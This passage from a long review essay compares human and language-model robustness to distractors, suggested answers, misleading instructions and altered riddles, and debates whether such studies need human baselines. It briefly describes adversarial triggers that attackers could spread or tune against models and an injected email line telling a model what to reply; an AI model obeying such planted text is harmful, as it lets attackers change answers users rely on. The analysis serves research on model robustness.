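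The human score is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 students. If about 36 of them noticed their trap, the rate for similar students could plausibly be from 70% to 92%. None of the published percentages equals a whole number of students out of 43, so some answers are apparently missing from the totals. Each student got one trap problem, so together they saw at most 43 of the 155 that the models answered.

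Students who missed the trap were then told that the problem might contain one and tried again, which raised the score to 95.1%. This shows that most of them could find the trap once they looked for it. The models got a warning before their only attempt, which raised GPT-4's score from 35.5% to 50.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 19.0% to 40.7%. These gains cannot fairly be compared with the students' gain, because being asked to try again is a strong hint that the first answer was wrong.

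MathTrap meets the basic requirement of testing people on both versions, but Zhao and colleagues kept a trap only if GPT-3.5 failed it at least once in five attempts, and they had no similar rule for people. This filter is much weaker than the search that produced the cat fact. The scoring may matter more, because GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the traps, and its own score fell from 35.5% to 24.5% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them instead.

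A more basic difficulty is that traps and distractors call for different responses. Someone who ignores the added height in the triangle problem and works from the perimeter gets an area of about 43.3 cm². Ignoring an unneeded detail would be right on a distractor test, but on MathTrap it is the mistake. A model that had learned to discard unneeded numbers might therefore improve on GSM-IC and get worse on MathTrap. The students' score is evidence that people notice when a problem makes no sense, which is a different ability from ignoring an irrelevant remark.

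### Extra rows, unrelated words and source labels

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, came closer to a matched baseline for questions with irrelevant material added. Their puzzles pair words with symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. The altered version adds an unrelated row that pairs "pillow" with A P.

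The participants were mostly students at Brown University. The study randomly assigned 18 people to each version. Everyone answered four puzzles and saw the correct answer after each, and the models likewise received the earlier puzzles and answers. The study did not select only the rows that fooled a model.

The extra row lowered the share of expected answers by about 25 percentage points, both for people and for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B. The human and model losses may differ more than this suggests, because with 72 answers in each human group, the 25-point loss is uncertain by at least 15 points in either direction. Still, the students clearly did not just ignore the extra row.

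Other changes to the words affected people and models differently. The table shows approximate losses in percentage points, measured against the ordinary puzzle in the first two rows and against a version that showed only the symbols in the last.

| Change | People | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra row | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unrelated words throughout | 15 | 50 | 60 | – |
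| Unrelated word in the last row only | 50 | 50 | 80 | 40 |

When all the words were unrelated, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", people mostly ignored them and followed the symbols, while the models did much worse. Only eight people took this version, and six more took it with the rows in a different order. But when the words began with "square", "rectangle" and "circle" and ended with "lime", people did worse too, giving about half as many of the expected answers. People seem able to ignore material when all of it is plainly useless, but have trouble when most of it looks meaningful.

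Musker and colleagues write in their introduction that models "struggle when irrelevant semantic distractors are present." This describes only the puzzles with unrelated words. On the puzzles with an extra row, people struggled just as much as models did. The researchers also acknowledge that analogies have no strictly correct answers, so a person who gave "lime" unexpected symbols may have had a reason.

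In at least one experiment, the added text apparently affected people more than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had 505 people judge news comments with and without logical fallacies. Depending on their group, they saw either no label or one attributing the comments to a human, an AI or both. The study concludes, in its full title, that such labels biased people's judgments more than those of language models.

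Who wrote a comment doesn't affect whether its logic is sound, so the label is a distractor and the group without one is the clean condition. Someone unsure about an argument may still have some reason to consider its source, but nobody would have a similar reason to consult a fact about cats during a probability problem. The result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that people always ignore irrelevant text better than models do, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond to the cat fact.

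### Suggested answers and anchoring

The cat paper's question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" resembles a procedure psychologists have used for half a century. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this pull towards a number one has just seen anchoring.

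A common measure of it is

anchoring index = (estimate after high number − estimate after low number) ÷ (high number − low number),

which is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if people simply repeat it. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Recent studies of anchoring in models often take their human figures from older experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports a typical shift of 7.17 percentage points in six small models, including GPT-2, compared with 20 points in the wheel-of-fortune experiment on people. It rightly treats the human figure as historical context, because that figure comes from one question, whereas the models answered several.

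*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a more informative result for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. On general-knowledge questions the median index was exactly 0, so the suggested number made no difference. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model nearly always repeated the suggested number. The human figure used for comparison, again from earlier research, is about 0.49. People tend to be pulled partway toward the suggested number even when they know something about the answer, but the model showed no such partial effect. However, the test did not include questions whose answers the model partly knew, where a partial effect would be most likely to appear.

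Repeating the suggested number is also sensible when a question is about something invented, since there is no other information to use. For a mathematics problem, the suggestion should therefore matter most when the solver can't work out the answer. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that confident models resisted suggested numbers even when their own answers were wrong, and that high numbers influenced answers more than low ones. The 175 suggested in the cat paper was far above the correct answer of 61, so a suggestion of 20 might have had less effect.

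*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) tested both people and models, but their results can't be compared. The 289 people answered eight questions, while the twelve models, from the GPT-4 generation and earlier, answered 20. The study also scored the two groups with different measures. It had no clean condition for people, since every group of people saw a suggested number.

Their human participants gave estimates closer to the suggested number when it came before some background information than when it came after. If the same holds for word problems, people would resist the cat paper's hint better where it was placed, after the problem, than before it. The reported effect of order, 0.52 standard deviations, does not match the averages in their paper, which imply nearly 0.8, so the result needs an independent check.

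Wu and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model that reads text in order cannot avoid anchoring. At most, their argument shows that an earlier number leaves some trace in the model's calculations, which may be too small to change an answer, as with gpt-oss-120B's index of 0. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) also found no change in several models in a pricing test, though the index was about 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5.

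The wording and setting of the test also matter. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring by crossing nine models with different instructions, distances between the numbers, ways of presenting them, questions and rules for extreme answers, for a total of 2,430 combinations. It aimed to show that researchers making reasonable choices could reach conflicting conclusions. A human result from an old experiment matches the conditions of at most a few of those combinations.

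Even a properly matched test would not show why someone gave the suggested answer. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins distinguishes starting from a number and adjusting too little from deferring to advice unless there is a clear reason not to. Both produce the same answer. DeepSeek R1's working on the triangle problem looks more like deference, since it wrote that the problem suggested something near 175. A pupil who read the same hint in an exam might well assume that the teacher put it there to help, whereas there is no reason to defer to a wheel of fortune.

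Based on anchoring research, a hint would probably mislead some people on problems they found hard. We can't tell from these studies whether the hint of 175 would mislead people more or less often than it misled R1, because none of them gave people and models the same problem with and without a suggested answer.

### No human scores on the best-known distractors

There seems to be no published test of humans on the items from GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp or the cat paper, although a small informal one could easily have gone unnoticed. People who think humans would obviously ignore the cat fact and people who doubt it are therefore both relying on evidence from other tasks.

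GSM-IC would be easy to give to people. Its off-topic sentences come from five simple templates, such as one that states a person's shoe size. Shi and colleagues took care that sentences about things relatives might share, such as money, would not change the amount available to the family. Testing people would show whether they agree that these sentences make no difference.

GSM-NoOp, the set with the undersized kiwis, is harder to use because Apple never released it, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post that repeats the tests on models from 2026. The post instead uses irrelevant clauses generated with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study, but outsiders can't measure how far people's accuracy would fall on the same questions. A matched baseline would have to test both people and models on newly written clauses.

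The cat paper doesn't have this obstacle, because Rajeev and colleagues released their triggers. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Irrelevant facts about cats added to math problems increase LLM errors* thought calls for a human control group missed the point, because the paper's main conclusion was that models need better defences. How people would perform doesn't affect that conclusion, but it does determine whether the paper's statement that humans ignore the triggers is true.

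## People and models given the same misleading instructions or familiar wording

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, compared language models with people using an expectation about people that they had not tested. They had models judge whether one sentence implies another, which is also the task in HANS. They wrote more than 30 versions of the request. Some asked for this judgment, some asked for a different task, and some replaced the request with an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long. In most cases the models learned the task just as quickly with the unrelated remarks as with proper instructions. Webson and Pavlick expected a person to do better with an informative instruction than with "irrelevant chitchat", so they doubted that models understood instructions as people do.

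### Instructions that ask for another task

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) compared people with four models on the same 194 test items. The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one test item, followed by four control items. They dropped 93 of the 597 participants for finishing all five questions in less than 33 seconds, which left 504. The newest model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the model scores are now out of date.

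In one item, a passage about Milan, home of the La Scala opera house, was followed by the irrelevant remark "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities" and then by "La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy?", with the options yes and no. People weren't told to judge whether the passage implied the last sentence, but they generally did, and they did about as well as people given a proper instruction. When the remark was a complaint about word endings in Middle English, people scored 79%, two of the models 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Each model score comes from twelve items, so these differences amount to one or two answers.

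This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing people on off-topic trivia like the cat fact. It is better evidence than the research on seductive details because people had to answer a question printed next to the remark. Each person saw only one test item, so nobody had learned from earlier items to expect stray remarks. However, Webson and colleagues deliberately chose easy sentence pairs. A distraction can do more harm in a long probability calculation, where people can lose their place, than in checking where an opera house is.

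The misleading instructions set a different task from judging whether a passage implies a sentence. In one item, Webson and colleagues gave a passage stating that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and asked whether it had lots of words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but someone judging implication would answer no. They chose every misleading item so that the two tasks had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing.

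People mostly did what the instruction asked. When it asked whether the first sentence had the same meaning as the second, nobody answered as if it had asked whether the first implied the second. GPT-4 and an older model, T0++, did so every time, and the other two models did so 60% of the time. The human result comes from only about 13 people, because each instruction had five items, each item went to about three people, and the researchers later excluded some of them. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its scores varied a lot between instructions.

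Whether these instructions misled anyone depends on what counts as the right answer. If a robustness test treats implication as the real question, the people failed almost completely and the models were highly robust. But the only explicit request came from the experimenter, so the mistake was to ignore it. If someone instead asked a model to summarise an email containing the line "Reply only with the word yes", the mistake would be to obey that line. A test-taker has to work out whose instruction it is, and these items gave people no reason to doubt that the instruction was meant for them.

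The published conclusion that people follow misleading instructions "faithfully" is a bit strong. After the test item, everyone answered two control items with misleading-type instructions and two with a proper instruction to judge implication. Of the 504 people, 384 got both implication items right, but only 238 followed the instructions on both of the others. If the answers within each pair were independent, accuracy per item was about 87% with the proper instruction and 69% with the misleading type. On the misleading test items, those 238 people followed the instruction much more closely than the whole group did, but choosing people this way also selects those who read instructions most literally.

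Experience with language research may also make people follow instructions less closely. In two small pilots, 29 people who had never taken part in such research followed misleading instructions more strictly than 67 unscreened people. Regular participants may have learned to recognise the implication task and do it by default. Webson and colleagues considered this result inconclusive.

In a further pilot, undergraduates answered 32 items in a row with the same instruction. One student who saw the zoning remark every time reported some confusion, because "that statement was included in every question, but it didn't seem relevant". The students with that remark still did nearly as well as the one with a proper instruction. Another student was asked whether sentences were paraphrases but got feedback based on whether one implied the other, and soon worked out the real task. The pilot had only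 a handful of students and mainly shows that people reinterpret an instruction that doesn't seem to fit.

Webson and colleagues withdrew the half of the earlier criticism that concerned irrelevant remarks but kept the half about misleading instructions. People also perform well when given an irrelevant remark, so a model's good performance with one is no evidence that it fails to understand instructions.

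### Riddles with the trick removed

A question can also mislead through its form, as in the earlier example of one pound of bricks and two pounds of feathers. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays a single night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because Monday comes after Sunday. Someone who remembers the original, or just recognises that the question sounds like a riddle, may still mention the horse. In some other pairs, the original answer is more clearly wrong. In one riddle, a driver with broken headlights avoids a black dog in a town painted black where no street lights work, because it is daytime.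 In the altered version it is night and the street lights are working, so "it was daytime" contradicts the text.

The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people from Princeton University's participant pool. Each person answered three riddles and three altered versions, with no time limit. They worked on paper in a quiet room on campus, which made it hard to consult a chatbot.

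The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model could reproduce almost word for word in a separate memorisation check.

| | Real riddles | Trick removed | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
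| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Average of the models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |

On average, models did far better on the real riddles, while people did far better on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people and models fail in opposite directions. All nine models did worse when the trick was removed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points and beat the human average on both kinds of question. The other eight averaged about 46% on the altered versions.

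A real riddle and its altered version are different questions with different answers, and the real one is usually much harder for people, so these drops are not distraction effects. A clean version of the cowboy question would be something like "A man arrived on Sunday and stayed one night. On what day did he leave?" Nearly everyone would presumably answer correctly, and the gap between their score and the score on the altered riddle would show how much the riddle form misleads. Without that comparison, the 30 points that people gained when the trick was removed mostly show that riddles are hard.

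The error analysis partly makes up for this, because it shows how people and models reached their answers. The researchers classed an answer as inventive if it relied on wordplay or an unusual reading, and as literal if it took the question at face value. Models gave inventive answers to 49.7% of the altered questions, which no longer contained the trick, and people to 11.6%. Of the models' errors on these questions, 90.8% were inventive, so models answered wrongly as if the trick were still there about 45% of the time, compared with at most 11.6% for people.

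People's errors on the real riddles had more varied causes. Only 57.6% came from reading the riddle literally. The rest, about 21% of all their answers to real riddles, came from looking for a trick and settling on one that didn't work. In those cases, people failed to solve a hard problem but weren't misled by the wording. So "opposite directions" fairly describes the scores, but it makes the two failures sound more alike than they are.

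### What the models remembered

To test whether the models already knew the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest, word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 13 of the 30 almost exactly. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", while no model could complete some of the others.

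Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them. When a model reproduced a particular riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to solve the altered version. The odds of solving the altered version fell by 24% for each standard deviation of extra recall. One such drop would lower accuracy from 50.7% to about 44%.

This fits the argument in *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) that the strengths and weaknesses of language models follow from their training to predict the next word of internet text. In that text, the phrase "rode into town on Sunday" nearly always leads to the answer that Sunday is the horse's name.

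But memory can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models at the top of that test, recited the same number of riddles, yet one solved 34.6% of the altered versions and the other 86.0%. Apparently, a model can recite a riddle and still detect a change to it. Qwen3.5 could recite only one riddle and still failed about half of the altered versions, so a model may treat anything in that style as a trick question even when it can't recite the riddle.

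### Limits of the riddle experiment

The models had little opportunity to check their first idea. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine used extended reasoning. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 because the responses took too long, but left the other models at their default settings, so their claim is correct only if those eight don't reason by default. The request for a definitive answer and one sentence of explanation also discouraged the models from working through the problem at length. People could think for as long as they liked and cross things out. The fairest human comparison would be with people who had to answer immediately.

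People also had more context than the models. Each person saw real and altered riddles mixed together, whereas the models received each question separately. Someone who has just seen two questions with obvious answers may stop looking for tricks, while someone who has just struggled with two real riddles may look harder. Comparing only each person's first answer with the models' answers would avoid this, but with 100 people, that would leave only about 50 answers for each kind of question.

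The participants came from one university's pool and received course credit or $10. Students answering six questions in a quiet room are probably more careful than most people who meet a riddle, so 80.5% may be a generous estimate for adults in general. But the students scored about 34 points above the average for the models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so less careful people could score much lower than the students and still beat that average.

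The researchers also loosened the scoring after registering their plan. They had intended to accept one answer per question but found that some others worked just as well. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet. The intended answer is that it isn't raining, but the researchers also accepted that the umbrella is big. For the altered cowboy question, they also accepted that the horse is called Sunday, as long as the cowboy leaves on Monday.

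The change to the scoring rule worked against the main finding, which makes it less suspect than most changes made after seeing the data. Under the original, stricter rule, people scored 36.7% on real riddles and 77.4% on altered ones, a gap of about 41 points instead of 30. The gap for models was also larger. The appendix reports the results under that rule, and the conclusion is the same.

### One changed word in an everyday scene

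In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that people and models failed in similar ways, whereas Fascendini and colleagues had found them failing in opposite ways. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short scenes, each with a missing word and two options for it. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. If the soup is on the table instead, "colder" is the better answer. People and models nearly always got the stove version right and often got the table version wrong.

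The changed word alters the correct answer, so this is not a standard distractor test. But in the table version, turning on the stove doesn't affect the soup and can mislead readers into answering "warmer", much as an unneeded number can mislead a pupil into adding it.

The human participants were 142 people recruited on Mechanical Turk in January 2025, not counting 20 others whom the researchers excluded for inattention or very fast answers. Each person completed 55 scenes, which gives about 18 human answers per scene. The table compares people's accuracy with the preference of Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. The preference is the model's score for the correct word minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means that the wrong word scored higher. Random guessing would give people an accuracy of 50%.

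| Kind of scene | People correct | Gemma's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| Action leaves its state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| Action leaves it in place | 70% | −1.0 |
| Compass directions, distant landmark | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

In the compass scenes, something is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the thing is now. It is still to the north. Both people and the model did somewhat better when the thing was a city than when it was a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture a city on a map but a painting in a room, where few people think in compass directions.

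Across all the kinds of scene, the correlation between human accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's preference was 0.89. This is close to a best case, because Gemma matched people better than the other models did and averaging over many scenes removes much of the noise. In a follow-up that changed only incidental words, the correlation for individual scenes was 0.40.

In that follow-up, 79% of people correctly chose "colder" when coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when stew was on the table. Careless readers would have been right about half the time, so nearly everyone must have thought the stew was heating up. Some may have expected the details to be relevant, as described earlier, and assumed the stove was in the story because it was heating the stew. The answer options made this worse, because turning on a stove doesn't make food on a table colder, and readers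 had to infer that the stew was cooling anyway. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity and asked only for the more likely option.

People often failed to use knowledge they had. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could usually work out that the soup had been on the table. In Firestone's terms, this looks like a failure of performance rather than competence.

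### Checking that the human errors were real

Low human accuracy on Mechanical Turk may be due to participants guessing or using a chatbot to answer, rather than to pattern matching.

To test for guessing, the researchers recruited a second group and, later in the session, repeated the questions they had answered incorrectly. They report a correlation of 0.60 between people's accuracy on the first and second showings. This is moderate consistency, but such a correlation can arise just because some people are better at the task than others. The share of repeated questions that people got wrong again would be a more direct measure. Guessers would repeat about half of their errors, so a share well above half would show that people believed their wrong answers.

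The researchers also found that the odds of a second error were 3.84 times higher after a first error. Calculating that ratio requires repeating questions people had first answered correctly, but the methods section describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. The results section also lists 70 people in this group and 46 models, while the methods section lists 49 and 25. These discrepancies look like leftovers from an earlier draft, and the main result doesn't depend on them, but the retest supports it less strongly than it first appears to.

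The stew result is in some ways better evidence against guessing than the retest, since guessing can't produce an accuracy near zero.

To check for machine-written answers, Studdiford and Lupyan measured how closely each person's answers matched those of two language models. If some participants were chatbots, their answers should match unusually closely and form a second peak in the distribution. A statistical test showed no sign of a second peak (p = 0.43). This makes a large group of automated participants unlikely, but the test might miss a few, and it would miss people who consulted a chatbot only occasionally.

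The researchers also identified attention heads, small components that pass information between words inside the models, and sorted them by whether they responded more to incidental content ("painting" or "mountain") or to the relation that determines the answer ("north" or "south"). Switching off the content heads made Gemma's pattern of successes and failures much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence about why the models resemble people, but only indirect evidence that people's errors have the same cause, because researchers can't do the same experiment on people.

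### Why one study finds opposite failures and the other shared ones

The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer.

| | Fascendini and colleagues | Studdiford and Lupyan |
|---|---|---|
| What tempts the test-taker | The form of a known riddle | An everyday association, such as stoves and heat |
| Questions | 30 pairs, free answers | 433 scenes, two options each |
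| People | 100 in a university room | 142 online |
| Models | Nine, reportedly without extended reasoning | 46, mostly small open ones, and a few stronger ones |
| Main comparison | Average accuracy on two kinds of question | Whether the same questions are hard for both |

The most important factor is probably whether the wording tempts people and models toward the same wrong answer. Everyone knows that stoves heat soup, and models learn the same association from what people write. Far fewer people know by heart the 30 riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used. They dropped only eight of 600 human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, while some models could recite 13 of the 30. A person who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday has no remembered answer to give, so the altered version may just look like an easy question. The human score therefore measures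 how well people handle the form of a riddle, but not how well they resist an answer they already know.

Familiar wording can mislead people even when they know the answer. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a well-known demonstration in which people have to name the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat. Many answer without noticing that Snoopy is a dog, though they notice more often when the question calls him a mouse, which is less like a dog. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT on such questions, and the model flagged some of the false ones. Psychologists use these questions because people fall for them, so the questions favour the model, just as the search for the cat fact favours people.

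Teaching people the 30 real riddles before testing them on the altered versions would separate the two explanations. If they then bring up the horse, people and models differ largely because of what they have read. If they still answer Monday, people are better than models at noticing that a familiar question has changed.

The choice of models and settings matters too. The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's paper shared fewer of people's errors, although its title refers to shared mechanisms. People averaged 71% on the scenes, Gemma 4 12B averaged 61%, and a larger Gemma model did about as well as people. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek R1 scored 90%. R1 still wrote longer reasoning for the scenes that people got wrong more often. Those scenes seem to have been harder for R1 too, but it usually reached the right answer, so counting errors alone would not reveal the similarity.

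The conditions under which people are tested can change how they rank against models as much as the models' settings can. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated a test in which people had easily beaten models at understanding short statements. People did well again when they could look back at the statement while answering, but when they couldn't, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4, then two years old. The 2026 version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements*, adds that people and the weaker models had particular trouble with the same questions, which invite a reasonable inference that the statement doesn't strictly support. Studdiford and Lupyan found something similar.

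Finally, the two studies measure different things. A correlation shows whether people and a model find the same questions hard, but not which of them fails more often. If people score 90%, 80% and 70% on three kinds of question and a model scores 50%, 40% and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is 40 points worse on every kind. Fascendini and colleagues compared averages, so they could have missed a shared pattern within the altered riddles. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether the altered riddles that fooled the most models also fooled the most people.

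Whether changes to instructions affect people as much as models can depend on the kind of change. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave human annotators and models the same labelling tasks with altered instructions. New sets of labels or a new label format changed the answers of both people and models. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. People are used to reading past typing errors, and reversing the order doesn't change what the labels mean, but a new set of labels can change how annotators understand the question.

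The riddles give the clearest evidence that people are harder to mislead than models, at least when the model has little chance to think and the person hasn't memorised the original riddle, though one of the nine models still outscored people. The everyday scenes suggest the opposite for the strongest models, which avoided many mistakes that people made. The misleading instructions don't show who is more easily misled, because people and models interpreted the task differently. People and the 2023 models did about equally well on the irrelevant remarks, which most resemble the cat fact.

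## When a robustness study needs human test-takers

Whether a robustness study needs human test-takers depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Reporting that a model gave a wrong answer after a sentence about cats was added to a math problem makes no claim about people, but saying that a person would have ignored the sentence does. Most of the arguments over whether the cat paper needed human test-takers appeared in July 2025 in the Hacker News thread *Irrelevant facts about cats added to math problems increase LLM errors*, where commenters gave opinions, mostly without data.

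### What everyday experience can show

The simplest argument for testing people is that claims about human behavior need evidence. One commenter wrote that authors should either measure human performance or not discuss it.

The best reply is that we already know a good deal about people. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all everyday arithmetic comes with irrelevant information, and that an adult who couldn't check a restaurant bill because a child had drawn cats on it would be severely impaired. This evidence makes it very unlikely that a stray remark would ruin most adults' arithmetic.

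But everyday experience can only rule out a large drop in human accuracy, and Rajeev and colleagues didn't find a large drop in DeepSeek R1's accuracy either. Its error rate probably rose by less than one percentage point, once we adjust for its three chances to fail. Nobody would notice if drawings of cats made diners add up one more bill in a hundred incorrectly.

### Shared failures and faulty questions

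A human baseline can also separate mistakes that people share from mistakes peculiar to models. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) tries to do this through its researchers' judgment. They looked at models' wrong answers to 50 problems and recognised many habits of mathematics and engineering students, such as ignoring a condition in the question. Several models seemed to assume that an unfamiliar game called fric-frac-froe would end in a draw, as tic-tac-toe does. The only failure the researchers considered "rather unique to models" was not supplying an obvious unstated assumption. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview proposed a solution in which a runner runs in a swimming pool.

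The pool example is persuasive, but the classification rests on the researchers' impressions of students. Some people also give absurd answers to word problems. Children, for example, have calculated a captain's age from the number of sheep and goats he had. Giving students the pool problem would be a better test.

A model's mistake needs fixing whether or not people make it too, but knowing whether they do can help to find the cause. If people fail in the same way, the question itself may be misleading. The models' training is a more likely cause when people and models fail in opposite ways, as they did on the riddles.

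Human test-takers can also expose faulty questions. One commenter noted that models would make far more errors if someone replaced over half of a question with text from *Great Expectations*, but those errors would be evidence of a flawed study, not of anything about the models. Real faults are subtler, as when fewer than 1% of people chose the intended answer to a question about stew on a table. That result showed that a model's "wrong" answer to the question was weak evidence of poor reasoning.

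Human validation, such as the manual check by Rajeev and colleagues, finds many of these faults with less effort. A few readers who don't know the intended answer can help identify ambiguous questions like the one about undersized kiwis. If half of all readers would disagree with the intended answer, the chance that ten readers all agree with it is only about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If a fifth would disagree, the chance is about 11%. This is a good reason to run a small pilot, but not a full baseline.

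### Defects, attacks and copies

The main argument against a human baseline is that a defect in a model is still a defect even if people share it. One commenter observed that people leak secrets all the time, but that it would be strange to say so in response to a paper on a new Spectre attack, which steals data through a flaw in computer processors. If a fraudster can change a model's answer by adding a suggested number, the fraud works whether or not the same number would mislead an accountant.

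However, human data can help developers with limited time decide which defects to fix first, even though it doesn't affect whether a defect exists. Another commenter argued that people are a natural benchmark for models because organisations use people wherever simpler systems can't do the job. If a model copes with stray remarks better than the clerks who do the same work, its developers may have more urgent problems to fix.

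A model's failures differ from a person's because every copy of the model can share them. Rajeev and colleagues warn that their triggers can be "widely disseminated", allowing widespread attacks. Suppose a clerk and a model each get 5% of 10,000 invoices wrong, or 500. If a second clerk checks every invoice and makes independent mistakes at the same 5% rate, both clerks will be wrong on only about 25. A second copy of the model that fails on the same invoices will leave all 500 errors in place. An attacker can also try thousands of sentences on a model in private, whereas a clerk who received 20 versions of one invoice would probably become suspicious.

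But people's mistakes aren't independent either. With the harder prices in Lawson and colleagues' first study, 37% of people gave the same wrong total for Joey's chips. Two people picked at random would therefore both give that total about 14% of the time, so a second person would be a poor check on the first. The argument from copies is a good reason not to compare average accuracy alone, but it doesn't justify leaving people out, because we have to test people to find out how often two of them fail on the same question.

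### Choosing and paying the participants

One commenter wrote, "We can easily cherry pick our humans to fit any hypothesis". The scores on HANS show that this is a serious worry. Linguists scored 97% and online workers scored 76%, so a model that scored 85% would have been worse than the linguists but better than the online workers.

Someone replied that if half of a large group saw the distractors, weak solvers would appear in both halves. That is true, but it doesn't settle which group to recruit. A third commenter suggested people who can do word problems, such as reasonably competent high school students. That seems right for the cat fact, since the dispute is about whether people can ignore a sentence, not whether they know probability. Researchers can also name the group before collecting data, which leaves less room to pick a convenient one.

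Cost is a stronger objection to using human test-takers in some studies than in others. If ten problems take half an hour and participants earn $15 an hour, the counterbalanced test with 92 people described earlier would cost $690 in pay. The larger test, which needs 676 people to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 13%, would cost about $5,070. Ethics approval, recruitment and supervision add to both figures and may cost more than the pay.

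A smaller study may be worse than none if readers take "no significant effect" to mean that people were not distracted. One commenter sympathised with researchers, predicting that people would have complained about the sample size if they had run a modest human study, a complaint that would be fair for a study with 20 people per condition.

Informal evidence can still be useful when an error shows that a distraction caused it. A mathematics lecturer in Argentina described in the thread an exam question about the prices of two televisions that also mentioned their screen sizes. The lecturer no longer had the numbers, but guessed that about one student in 50 had put the sizes into the equations. Nobody would do that unless the sizes had misled them, so this error is informative even without a clean version of the question. But when the distraction is a fact about cats, only a comparison with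 the clean question can show whether it caused a wrong answer.

### Dropping the claim along with the baseline

Several commenters took a middle position, that researchers needn't study people as long as they make no claims about them. By this rule, two sentences in the cat paper need fixing. The introduction says that the triggers "are not contextual so humans ignore them". The conclusion, as a commenter quoted it, describes models as "often being distracted by irrelevant text that a human would immediately disregard." That statement isn't in the conclusion of the March 2025 version, so Rajeev and colleagues probably added it when they revised the paper in July.

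The two sentences make different claims. The one in the introduction covers all three triggers, including "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Rajeev and colleagues seem to use "not contextual" to mean that a trigger can follow any problem. But a person who reads that question has good reason to think it concerns the problem, so the claim is much more doubtful for the hint than for the cat fact. The sentence in the conclusion adds that people disregard the text "immediately". Supporting that would require measuring response times as well as accuracy.

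One commenter proposed changing "humans ignore them" to "the AI should ignore them". This works because it replaces a prediction about people with a standard for the model. The correct answer is the same with or without the trigger, so a reliable solver should give that answer regardless of what people do. In the conclusion, the authors could stop after "irrelevant text". Neither change affects the paper's results.

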